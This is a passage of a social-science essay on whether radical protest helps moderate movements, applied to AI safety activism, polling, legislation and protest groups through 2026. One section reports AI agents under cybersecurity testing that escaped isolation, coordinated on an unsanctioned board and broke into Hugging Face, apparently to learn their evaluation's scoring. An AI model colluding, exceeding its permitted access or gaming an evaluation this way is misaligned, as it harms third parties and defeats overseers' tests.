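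Robinson (2020), in *How Should Values Influence Social Science Research?*, accepts the statistics but objects to using Humphrey's vote to measure success, because Humphrey had defended the Vietnam War and posed arm in arm with Georgia's segregationist governor. Robinson also points out that people who rioted after King's murder were mostly expressing anger, not choosing a campaign tactic. That is a good reason not to use the study to assess their judgment, but less of a reason to ignore what happened to public debate afterwards.

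Robinson's other example is the Fair Housing Act, which Congress passed a week after King's death. It fits Kingdon's account closely, because the Senate had approved the bill in March and the House only had to accept it. Grief over King and fear of further riots could both have helped, and no one can separate their effects. Wasow describes Congress as adding the law's anti-riot clause after the assassination, but the clause was already in the Senate's version, so earlier riots explain it better.

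The study does not measure support for moderate organizations, and it can't isolate the effect of acting during a shock. The loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points near the April 1968 violence was no larger than the loss Wasow found for violent protest in general. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that violence caused a larger loss because it followed a shock.

Results may differ in other settings. Wasow cites work by Enos, Kaufman and Sands in which violent protest in Los Angeles moved voters toward the liberal side on some education measures. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Ryan Enos warns against applying the 1968 findings directly to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the destruction then was far greater. The 1968 findings are even weaker evidence about the effects of a peaceful road blockade.

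### When a window changes the answer

A shock draws attention without radical protest, and attention is what early radicals are best at getting. A shock can also make officials more likely to adopt a proposal that moderates have ready. The invented numbers used earlier to compare early and late action illustrate how these changes could affect the choice. Within each pair, only the extra attention from protest and the chance of a concession change, while the damage stays the same.

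| Situation | Gain from extra attention | Chance of a concession | Damage to moderates | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No moderates, ordinary times | 100 | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| No moderates, just after a shock | 10 | 5% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Established moderates, ordinary times | 40 | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| Established moderates, just after a shock | 10 | 60% | 6 | 0 |
| Established moderates, officials stalling as attention fades | 40 | 60% | 6 | 18 |

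When moderates are already established, a shock can first remove the case for radical action and later strengthen it. While officials are already acting, as Merkel was in March 2011, disruption adds little and risks drawing attention away from the issue. If they stall while the proposal still has a good chance, renewed attention becomes useful again. This is the strongest argument for radical action during a policy window, though neither the nuclear cases nor Wasow's study tests it directly.

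A close vote could reverse the answer again. In the last row, the damage would have to rise from 6 to 24 to cancel the gain. That could happen if disruption led to the defeat of the moderates' bill, as window-smashing may have done in the 1912 suffrage vote.

Where there are no moderates, as in the invented ferry campaign, a shock weakens the usual argument for radicals going first. For a small radical group, helping a few sympathetic experts write a measure that a minister could adopt that month might do more good than blocking another road.

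## What stage AI safety had reached by December 2026

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Unlike the invented ferry campaign, it had experts and institutes long before it drew crowds. By December 2026 it also had protest marches, several bills in Congress and a serious incident to cite as evidence. People who disagree about whether the cause is early or late can both cite good evidence, because they are usually looking at different scales. They may also be counting different people, since far more Americans object to a local data center than have ever joined an AI safety group.

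### Worry and salience

Americans worry about AI when pollsters ask about it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that in September 73 percent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though they worried more about people using it to hurt others. In the same poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC.

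Very few people put AI ahead of other problems, though. AP-NORC (2025) asks Americans every December to name five problems they want the government to work on, and AI was not among the ten most common answers in 2023, 2024 or 2025. The polling firm Echelon Insights (2025) did not include AI in the list of 15 issues it gave voters in October 2025. By the following June, Echelon Insights (2026) had added it, and 1 percent chose it as the country's biggest issue. The July figure, published by the news site Puck (2026), was 2 percent.

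Gallup asks people to name the most important problem in their own words. It has no separate category for AI, and very few answers fell into the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", in either Gallup (2026), which covers January to July, or Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which continues to September. Some people who had AI in mind may have talked about jobs instead, but no more than 3 percent named unemployment in any of those months.

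One poll gives a much higher figure. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35 percent of adults told AP-NORC in October that AI was among the most important issues in their vote.

| Poll | Date | What people had to do | Result for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC | December 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Name five problems | Not in the top ten |
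| Echelon Insights | June 2026 | Choose the two biggest issues from a list | 1% first, 4% first or second |
| Puck | July 2026 | The same | 2% first, 4% first or second |
| Gallup | January to July 2026 | Name the most important problem | Under 0.5%, except 1% in April (technology in general) |
| Gallup | August and September 2026 | The same | 1% in both months (technology in general) |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | October 2026 | Say which issues matter most to their vote | 35% |

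The October figure doesn't show that attention jumped after July, because people in the October poll could pick as many issues as they liked. In that poll, 85 percent picked the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care and 64 percent the Iran war. Together with AI, these add up to 337 percent, so the average person chose more than three of the five issues. Someone who picked AI as one of four concerns in October could easily have left it out of their top two in July.

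In April, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a leading issue for voters either. In Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 percent expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues in the midterm elections.

On this evidence, AI in late 2026 was probably near the start of Downs's second stage, alarmed discovery. Concern was widespread, pollsters had begun to list the issue and politicians were proposing solutions, but most people still ranked other problems higher. Gallup's monthly figures contain no earlier peak in 2026 from which attention could have fallen. But they don't measure news coverage, which may have risen well before the public changed its ranking of problems.

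### Whether AI fits Downs's conditions

Downs expected attention to fade when a problem hurts a minority much more than everyone else, comes from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and is no longer exciting. AI clearly meets the second condition, because large companies profit from it and many people find it useful. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, investors and AI executives backed a new network of political groups in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored AI and oppose those who did not.

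The first condition is harder to apply. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would escape, so the problem seems to fall outside Downs's account, as the Second World War did. But people had daily reminders of the war, which they don't have of a future catastrophe. Extinction risk therefore fails the condition as Downs worded it but may still fade from attention in the way he described.

Job losses could provide a reminder. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. That is already above Downs's usual limit of 15 percent, but his limit applies to people who suffer from a problem, and most of these workers still have their jobs.

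AI did not meet the third condition in 2026, because the news about it kept changing. New models arrived every few months, and an attack by AI agents on another company makes a more gripping story than continuing smog. AI therefore has a better chance of holding the public's interest than most of the problems Downs discussed, although people can get used to startling news.

### The Hugging Face break-in

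In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

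The break-in was sudden and unusual, and it revealed a danger that could become much greater, so it has several features of what Birkland called a focusing event. But its direct victim was a software company whose products most people have never used, and television had little to show. An investigation revealed much of the important detail only later.

Public attention hardly changed. Gallup finished its July interviews on the 19th, so August and September are the best months for comparison. The share of respondents who mentioned technology rose from under 0.5 percent to 1 percent, a level it had also reached in April. In a sample of 1,200 people, the size of July's, a few extra mentions could have produced that increase.

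Answers to the same Gallup question did change after the war with Iran began on February 28. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5 percent in February to 5 percent in March and 8 percent in April. Since the question detected the war within three weeks, it should also have detected a large public reaction to the break-in, even without a separate category for AI. The war and the coming elections may partly explain why there was no such reaction.

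Officials reacted more than the public did. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The lawsuit is the clearest effect because it is about the break-in itself.

It's much harder to say whether the break-in led to the bills and promises that followed. During one week in September, several current and former employees of AI companies said publicly that AI might kill everyone or that the companies were acting irresponsibly, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of the dangers. Those statements could have influenced legislators too. The break-in may have prompted some of them, but the dates alone can't show that.

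### Institutes first, marches later

Research institutes and policy groups existed well before anyone marched about AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California was founded in 2000 under a different name, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, started only in 2023.

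According to Transformer, safety advocates mostly worked inside AI companies, governments and think tanks. They had some success. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made AI companies disclose more about their systems, and Britain created a government institute that hired experts from leading companies to test models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had pushed for. But President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its law.

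The street protests were small at first. In 2024 Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said its protests were often very small because people who understood AI safety "tend to not like protesting". PauseAI doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal. A few other activists have tried hunger strikes and blockades.

In August 2026, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded Irreplaceable, which called a national walkout for October 20 to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every site had drawn that many, the total would have been about 1,200, but San Francisco may not have been typical.

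Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners. Several, such as Stop the AI Race, formed because of AI. Others, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen, were established groups that worked mainly on other causes. The organizers modeled the walkout on the nuclear freeze campaign. They said that Washington and Moscow had stepped back from the brink after the campaign's huge rally in 1982. That claim gives the campaign more credit than its results in Congress support.

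The other two large protests of the autumn are less well documented. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people on November 21 to a rally for a moratorium on advanced AI, which the group called its largest rally so far. On December 5, hundreds marched through London from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for disruptive protest, organized that march with a newer group, Pull The Plug UK. Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

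A thousand people is a lot for a group whose protests had often been tiny, but not for a mass movement. More than a thousand went to jail after the Seabrook occupation in 1977. AI safety was therefore at a late organizational stage judging by its institutes, which had staff and access to officials, but at an early stage judging by the number of members who would turn up.

### Binding, voluntary and proposed

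A demand to slow down AI was nowhere near becoming law in 2023. By December 2026 it had reached Congress, but the United States still had no federal law requiring the leading companies to slow down. Europe had the strongest binding rules. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) explains the powers the European Commission gained in August under the AI Act.

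In the United States, the demand came partly from inside the industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter didn't commit anyone to anything, but its signatories were harder to dismiss as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

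On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes its commitments as voluntary. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

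Members of Congress also proposed binding rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Three less sweeping proposals, compared in Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), took the more usual approach of creating a regulator. All three would place it in the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

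| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main provisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Binding | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | A request | Government support for an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later |
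| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not law | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with certain "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | A federal regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm to third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

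The accord has firmer dates than the bills, but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise may face only embarrassment. The SAFE AI Act would go much further, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it.

AI safety had two of the three signs of an open policy window, officials' attention and written proposals. It was doubtful that it had the third, a willing decision-maker, for anything binding. The administration had rescinded its predecessor's order and then chosen voluntary commitments, and the SAFE AI draft had only one Republican backer. The window for voluntary measures had already opened, and the companies and the White House had used it.

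### The case for "early" and the case for "late"

Someone who thinks AI safety is still early can point out that only 1 or 2 percent of Americans call AI the country's biggest issue. The group that organized the walkout was two months old at the time, and PauseAI's largest rally would fit in a school hall. Congress had passed none of the four bills. Opinion on AI had not settled along party lines either. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, so many people could still make up their minds without going against their party.

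This case is right about salience, mass membership and American legislation. It also fits the third stage of Moyer's plan, "ripening conditions".

Someone who thinks it is late can reply that experts had been working on the problem for more than twenty years and officials already knew which ones to consult. Moderates had got a fairly modest safety bill, SB 1047, through the California legislature, though the governor vetoed it in 2024. Two years later, Congress had draft bills that a committee could take up. Opponents had also organized, with their $100 million, so the movement could no longer escape their notice by starting quietly. By September 2026, the head of Anthropic was saying that companies must improve their models more slowly.

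By December 2026, AI safety had reached a late stage in professional organization, access to officials and getting its issue onto the agenda. These matter more to the bargaining argument than the size of a rally, because officials who wanted to make a concession could turn to institutes and draft bills. The case for calling the movement early is stronger when it comes to the contrast argument, because probably few Americans could name an AI safety institute.

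The growing support for a slowdown also changed who counted as radical. Asking for one in 2022 was an extreme demand, but it no longer set a group apart after more than 1,100 industry employees and the head of a leading company had asked for something similar. Calling for a total ban on superintelligence was still radical, at least to most companies, though the idea had sponsors in both chambers of Congress.

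### AI safety and the wider opposition

Much of the public anger about AI in 2026 was about data centers rather than extinction. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their local area, and that 48 percent of Americans were strongly opposed. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* lists complaints about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes angry residents in Minnesota, Virginia and New Jersey, some of them threatening legal action.

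In the September Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent opposed a data center in their community, nearly the same share as were concerned about human survival. But a resident who opposes a data center knows where it will be built and which local officials can stop it, while someone afraid of superintelligence has no obvious place to take their objection. In October, 30 percent of registered voters told Gallup that data center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress.

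| | AI safety | Jobs | Data centers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Wide concern, but few call AI the biggest issue | Rising worry among workers | Wide opposition, and a voting issue for many |
| Organizations | Old institutes, young protest groups | Long-established unions | Local campaigns, with help from national environmental groups |
| Policy | Mostly voluntary promises and proposed laws in the US | Employment contracts as well as laws | Decisions on individual sites |

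If all of these people belong to one movement, it is at a fairly late stage in both attention and organization, and it includes unions and consumer groups that have negotiated with governments for decades. If AI safety is a separate movement, it has experienced experts but few committed supporters, and the public agrees with it without making it a priority. The October walkout combined the two. Its organizers said they would not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", and one sign outside OpenAI called for water for people instead of data centers.

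Activists disagree about whether the different critics of AI should join together. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement gained from having many kinds of groups because they all agreed on slowing global warming. She wondered whether AI's critics could ever agree on a single goal like that. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thought a broad movement would end up supporting misguided proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, gave the example of data centers' water use, where the two sides could not even agree on the facts.

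PauseAI US takes a middle position and welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they support a pause. This partly solves the problem, because a nurse and a computer scientist can ask for the same thing for different reasons. It works less well once officials offer concessions. A county could satisfy everyone who lives near a proposed data center by refusing permission for it, but the company could then build it in the next state and train the same model there.

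## Whether radical AI protest helps at this stage

People who want the same limits on AI can disagree about whether to break the law to get them. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use civil disobedience, which the group forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore said later (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). The two men founded Stop AI in 2024, so the protest movement had a radical flank within about a year of PauseAI's first protest, but more than twenty years after the first AI safety institute opened.

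### Radical demands and radical tactics

PauseAI began with a demand that experts had already made. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking companies to pause AI development, and more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed it. The letter inspired PauseAI's name, and by 2026 the institute was the group's largest single funder. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. It protests outside companies' offices, and its American branch also meets with members of Congress.

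In a profile of Stop AI, the journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) writes that the group wants a permanent international ban on AI that can match or surpass people at most mental tasks. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. A third group, ControlAI, holds no demonstrations. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it runs advertising campaigns and has persuaded British legislators to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

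Stop AI is radical in both its demand and its tactics, while PauseAI is radical mainly in its demand. In Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, radical tactics made people like the moderates slightly more, but radical demands did not. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI is more likely than PauseAI to help other groups by contrast, and PauseAI could be one of the groups it helps. But the radical tactics in that experiment included property damage and violence, so blocking a door might have an even smaller effect.

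Stop AI has also attacked the moderates. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference popular with AI safety researchers and called a speaker a murderer. In April another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who warns about AI. This hostility makes it easier for moderates to say truthfully that they don't control Stop AI. It also means they probably couldn't persuade the group to pause its protests during negotiations, as the WSPU paused its militancy during its truces.

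### Blocked doors and hunger strikes

In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. The group hoped to use the trial to argue to a jury that AI could cause human extinction. That November an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena. The incident made national news, but Reichstadter was still awaiting trial in February 2026.

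On September 1, 2025, Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, also in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, soon started another outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Several technology and business publications covered the strikes, but neither company responded. In December, AI was still not in the top ten in AP-NORC's annual poll of public priorities. The poll could not detect a small effect, but the strikes did not make AI a leading public concern.

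The next year's protests had a more specific target: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better versions of themselves. Many safety advocates fear that people could lose control of this process. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters, many of whom wanted a ban on the practice. Police arrested four people for blocking the front doors. Pho (2026) identifies Reichstadter as one of them in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. An officer said all four would get a ticket and a court date. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* adds that the crowd included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

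Four days later, Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old activist, began a hunger strike at the same building. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not answered Davis's request for comment as of the fifth day. The strike reached its tenth day on December 2.

Hunger strikes are usually legal, and none of the blockades appears to have hurt anyone. Both tactics are much closer to the early suffragettes' interruptions than to arson, so research on violent flanks mostly doesn't apply to them.

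### Threats and an attack

Stop AI's worst crisis began with an argument about its message. In the fall of 2025 the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction because very frightened people "just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently disliked the change. In November, after Hall refused him access to the group's money, Kirchner allegedly hit Hall and said he had given up on nonviolence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner.

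Kirchner then disappeared, and a member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Callers had told police that he was threatening to murder people there, according to Goldman, but members of Stop AI said they knew of no specific threat. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

The dispute resembles splits in older movements, where a group that softened its approach lost some of its most committed members. Stop AI also reported its own co-founder, which shows that a group willing to break the law can restrain violence.

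On April 10, 2026, a man tried to set fire to Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened people at OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document in which the 20-year-old suspect had written about "our impending extinction", according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other crimes. His lawyers called it a property crime committed during "an acute mental health crisis", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May. Someone also fired a gun at the house within two days of the first attack, but it is unclear whether the shooting was related to AI.

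The suspect in the firebombing of Sam Altman's home had used the online forums of PauseAI and Stop AI but had no role in either group. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over two years, none of them an explicit call for violence. A PauseAI moderator warned him that calling for violence would get him banned, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). He asked Stop AI whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped using its forum after being told it would.

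The attack still hurt PauseAI. Elmore was flying to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed she faced questions about a man she had never worked with. This is the clearest harm to a moderate group in the short history of AI protest, and it was caused by someone who didn't belong to any organized flank.

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police later responded to several more threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Not all threats come from opponents of AI. *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (AFP, 2026) describes a man who threatened Anthropic's headquarters while talking to its chatbot, apparently as a joke after its answers frustrated him.

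*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that the company was working on such a system. A company that receives threats has good reason to watch for danger, but tracking activists in general could also make peaceful critics more cautious.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticizes both protest groups, argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. After Kirchner vanished, an adviser to Stop AI made a similar point and asked activists to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks that nonviolent protest gives anxious young people something else to do. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against blaming violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

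Both sides can cite the Altman suspect, who read the warnings about extinction and was turned away by moderators when he brought up violence. His case can't show whether the groups made an attack more or less likely. Both claims could be true, since frightening messages could create a danger that organized nonviolence then reduces.

### Four arguments about timing

In 2023, supporters of public protest argued that a loud demand for a pause would make licensing or compulsory testing look modest. The range of acceptable demands has widened since then, as the industry employees' 2026 open letter shows. But the Future of Life Institute's letter had called for a pause before PauseAI existed, and polls in 2023 found that most Americans already favored one. AI also changed enormously in those three years, which probably influenced the people who build it more than a small crowd outside their office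 did. Researchers could ask the employees who signed the 2026 letter what changed their minds.

Around 2023, some activists who supported lawful protest argued that more radical tactics would not help while companies and governments were saying they intended to regulate AI. Others replied that good intentions often come to nothing without pressure. The second view at first looked stronger, because President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI and the EU prepared to weaken its AI law. By December 2026 the first view was somewhat stronger again, because six companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and Congress had several proposals to consider. If the companies miss that deadline, or Congress lets the proposals die, activists will have a much better case for disruption, which is consistent with the invented numbers for policy windows.

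A third argument is about small protests. For a long time, PauseAI's protests in San Francisco drew 25 to 40 people. Critics within AI safety said that a movement that fails to grow for many months will probably stay small, so it gains little from starting early. They also worried that if people's first impression of the cause was a few odd protesters with signs, they would be harder to persuade later. Defenders answered that large protests nearly always depend on earlier organizing, and that an existing group can bring people out when an incident makes the danger obvious.

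PauseAI did eventually grow, and its November 2026 rally drew around 1,000 people, but it is less clear that the small protests caused the growth. Irreplaceable organized rallies at 50 sites within about two months of its founding, which suggests that a new group can skip the years of tiny AI protests. But it could do so because unions and older campaign groups had already done their own organizing, so its success partly supports the defenders too. Polls show wide concern about AI and strong support for safety rules, so if the small protests hardened the public against the movement, the effect was not large enough to prevent that. However, a few dozen people could hardly have moved national opinion in either direction.

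One argument for radical protest now is that AI may become uncontrollable before a mature movement exists. Some activists wanted mass protests to start before companies trained GPT-6, because they doubted that researchers would know how to make such a system safe by then. OpenAI had released GPT-6 models by November 2026, so by that timetable the movement is already late. Anthropic told investors that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement.

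Urgency makes waiting riskier, but it doesn't make disruption more effective. Suppose a movement has a 5 percent chance of winning a binding slowdown if it acts now, and a 30 percent chance if it spends five years building support first. Even with a 50 percent chance that five years is too long, waiting gives it a 15 percent chance of success. Acting now is better only if the chance of running out of time is above about 83 percent.

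That comparison is too favorable to waiting, because activists can usually protest now and keep building their movement. They have to choose only if protesting now would damage the movement later. The disagreement is therefore about how much damage disruption does, and people with the same fears about AI can reasonably differ on that. This may partly explain the gap that *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

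### Who could grant or accept a concession

Callender's hunger strike is unusually useful for testing the bargaining argument, because the activist published the terms for ending it. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would be enough. Four of them require somebody to concede something:

| Condition | Who could meet it |
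| --- | --- |
| A warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every Anthropic product | Anthropic |
| An end to Anthropic's AI research and training, with at least 80% of its cash and revenue going to lobbying for a treaty | Anthropic |
| A ratified treaty halting further AI research, development and training | National governments |
| Executive action to halt recursive self-improvement within the country | California or the federal government |

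The other four conditions for ending the strike include a decline in Callender's health past set limits and a decision that there are better uses of the time. These are humane, but they also mean the company can expect the strike to end without a concession.

The warning would be by far the easiest concession for Anthropic to make, since it had already told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI next, and a company that gives in to one hunger strike may expect more of them. The British government had less freedom to ignore hunger-striking suffragettes, because they were its prisoners and it would have been responsible for their deaths. Anthropic faces moral pressure and bad publicity, but Callender is not in its custody.

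Whether there is anyone to accept a concession depends on who makes it. A legislator in Washington who wanted to respond to the protests could turn to safety institutes, PauseAI US and the existing draft bills, as the argument for late action requires. But the movement hasn't caused enough disruption to make a concession urgent. Four arrests and a few people fasting put very little pressure on a company that has just completed the largest public offering in history, and even less on Congress.

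It is less clear whom a company would negotiate with. Safety institutes can advise it, but they can't promise that protesters will stop or that customers will be satisfied. Employees may be better placed to negotiate, because a company needs them and they can ask for a slower pace without blockading it. But a blockade could also annoy them more than anyone else.

### Whether company leaders count as moderates

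The head of Anthropic has called for companies to improve their models more slowly, yet activists kept protesting outside Anthropic. Company leaders like him resemble moderates in that they want partial change and officials listen to them. But they run the companies that the movement wants to restrain, and they profit from the technology, so it would be odd to count a chief executive's growing influence, by itself, as a gain for the movement.

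The choice of whom to count as moderates could change a study's result. Suppose protests frightened Congress into adopting a company's own plan, which was weaker than the one safety institutes wanted. A researcher who counted company leaders as moderates would record a positive flank effect, while one who counted only the institutes might record a negative effect.

The British suffrage campaign had similar figures. Sir Edward Grey was an ally when he voted for the 1912 suffrage bill and a target when suffragettes demanded action from the government he served in. Company leaders are probably best treated the same way, as targets when protesters want something from their companies and as possible allies when the leaders lobby for a law that would bind every company. Employees who signed the July letter fit the definition of moderates better, because they asked for a limited measure and do not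 control what their companies build.

### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

Radical protest can help moderates by contrast only if the public can tell the groups apart. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth had a big advantage here because both were well known. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that after the M25 blockade, over 92 percent of British adults surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, though the researchers thought that figure was much too high. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

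AI protest groups are much less established, and they are easy to confuse. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, protest outside the same companies and share some history. PauseAI organized a protest with Kirchner in 2024, although its American branch says it has not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded.

Journalists also have trouble keeping track of the groups. According to Farahn Morgan, Reichstadter was no longer connected with Stop AI by the time of his 2025 hunger strike. News reports still identified him as its co-founder, which is accurate but could easily lead readers to think he was a current member. After PauseAI supporters complained that Transformer's guide labeled them "anti-AI", the site added a note that not all the groups oppose every form of AI. If a specialist publication's readers needed that clarification, most people probably don't know the difference.

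On the day of the four arrests in San Francisco, police in New York arrested at least four people trying to block the entrance to the Nasdaq building in Times Square. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the New York protest by Stop Funding Billionaires, a group mainly worried about the risk to workers' pensions if AI shares collapse. One of the people arrested also objected to military uses of AI and demanded a freeze on reckless development. Someone who saw both sets of arrests on the news could easily conclude that the protesters belonged to one movement with the same complaints.

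Elmore expects people to learn to tell moderate and radical groups apart as AI becomes a bigger national issue. That seems likely, since familiarity has helped the public distinguish environmental groups. Until then, moderates have to make the difference clear themselves. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, did so in 2025 when it parted ways with its new director of public engagement, who had previously said that burning down AI laboratories would be the proper reaction to the danger.

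### What nobody has measured

In 2023 *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI activists could learn from European protests against genetically modified crops, noted that there was no significant research on whether AI protests work. Three years later, no poll or experiment appears to have measured a radical flank effect in AI protest. Polls measure whether people worry about AI or want safety rules, but not whether a blockade made anyone more willing to support PauseAI, a safety institute or a bill.

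The indirect evidence suggests that civil disobedience has made little difference to the moderates so far. Any benefit they get from looking reasonable by contrast is small even when the public knows the groups, and the blockades have been too limited to force a bargain. There is also no clear evidence that safety institutes have lost meetings or legislative support because of the blockades. The attack on Altman's home did more visible harm, because it took up PauseAI's time in the week the group went to lobby Congress.

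An experiment could at least test the contrast effect. All participants would read about the same lawful group and its proposal for compulsory safety tests. Half would also read about a second group holding a legal march, and the other half about a second group blocking an office door. If the effect were as small as in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, researchers would need about 800 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Additional participants could read about an attack by someone with no ties to either group. This would show how much such an attack harms peaceful groups, which AI activists need to know as much as whether their own blockades help.
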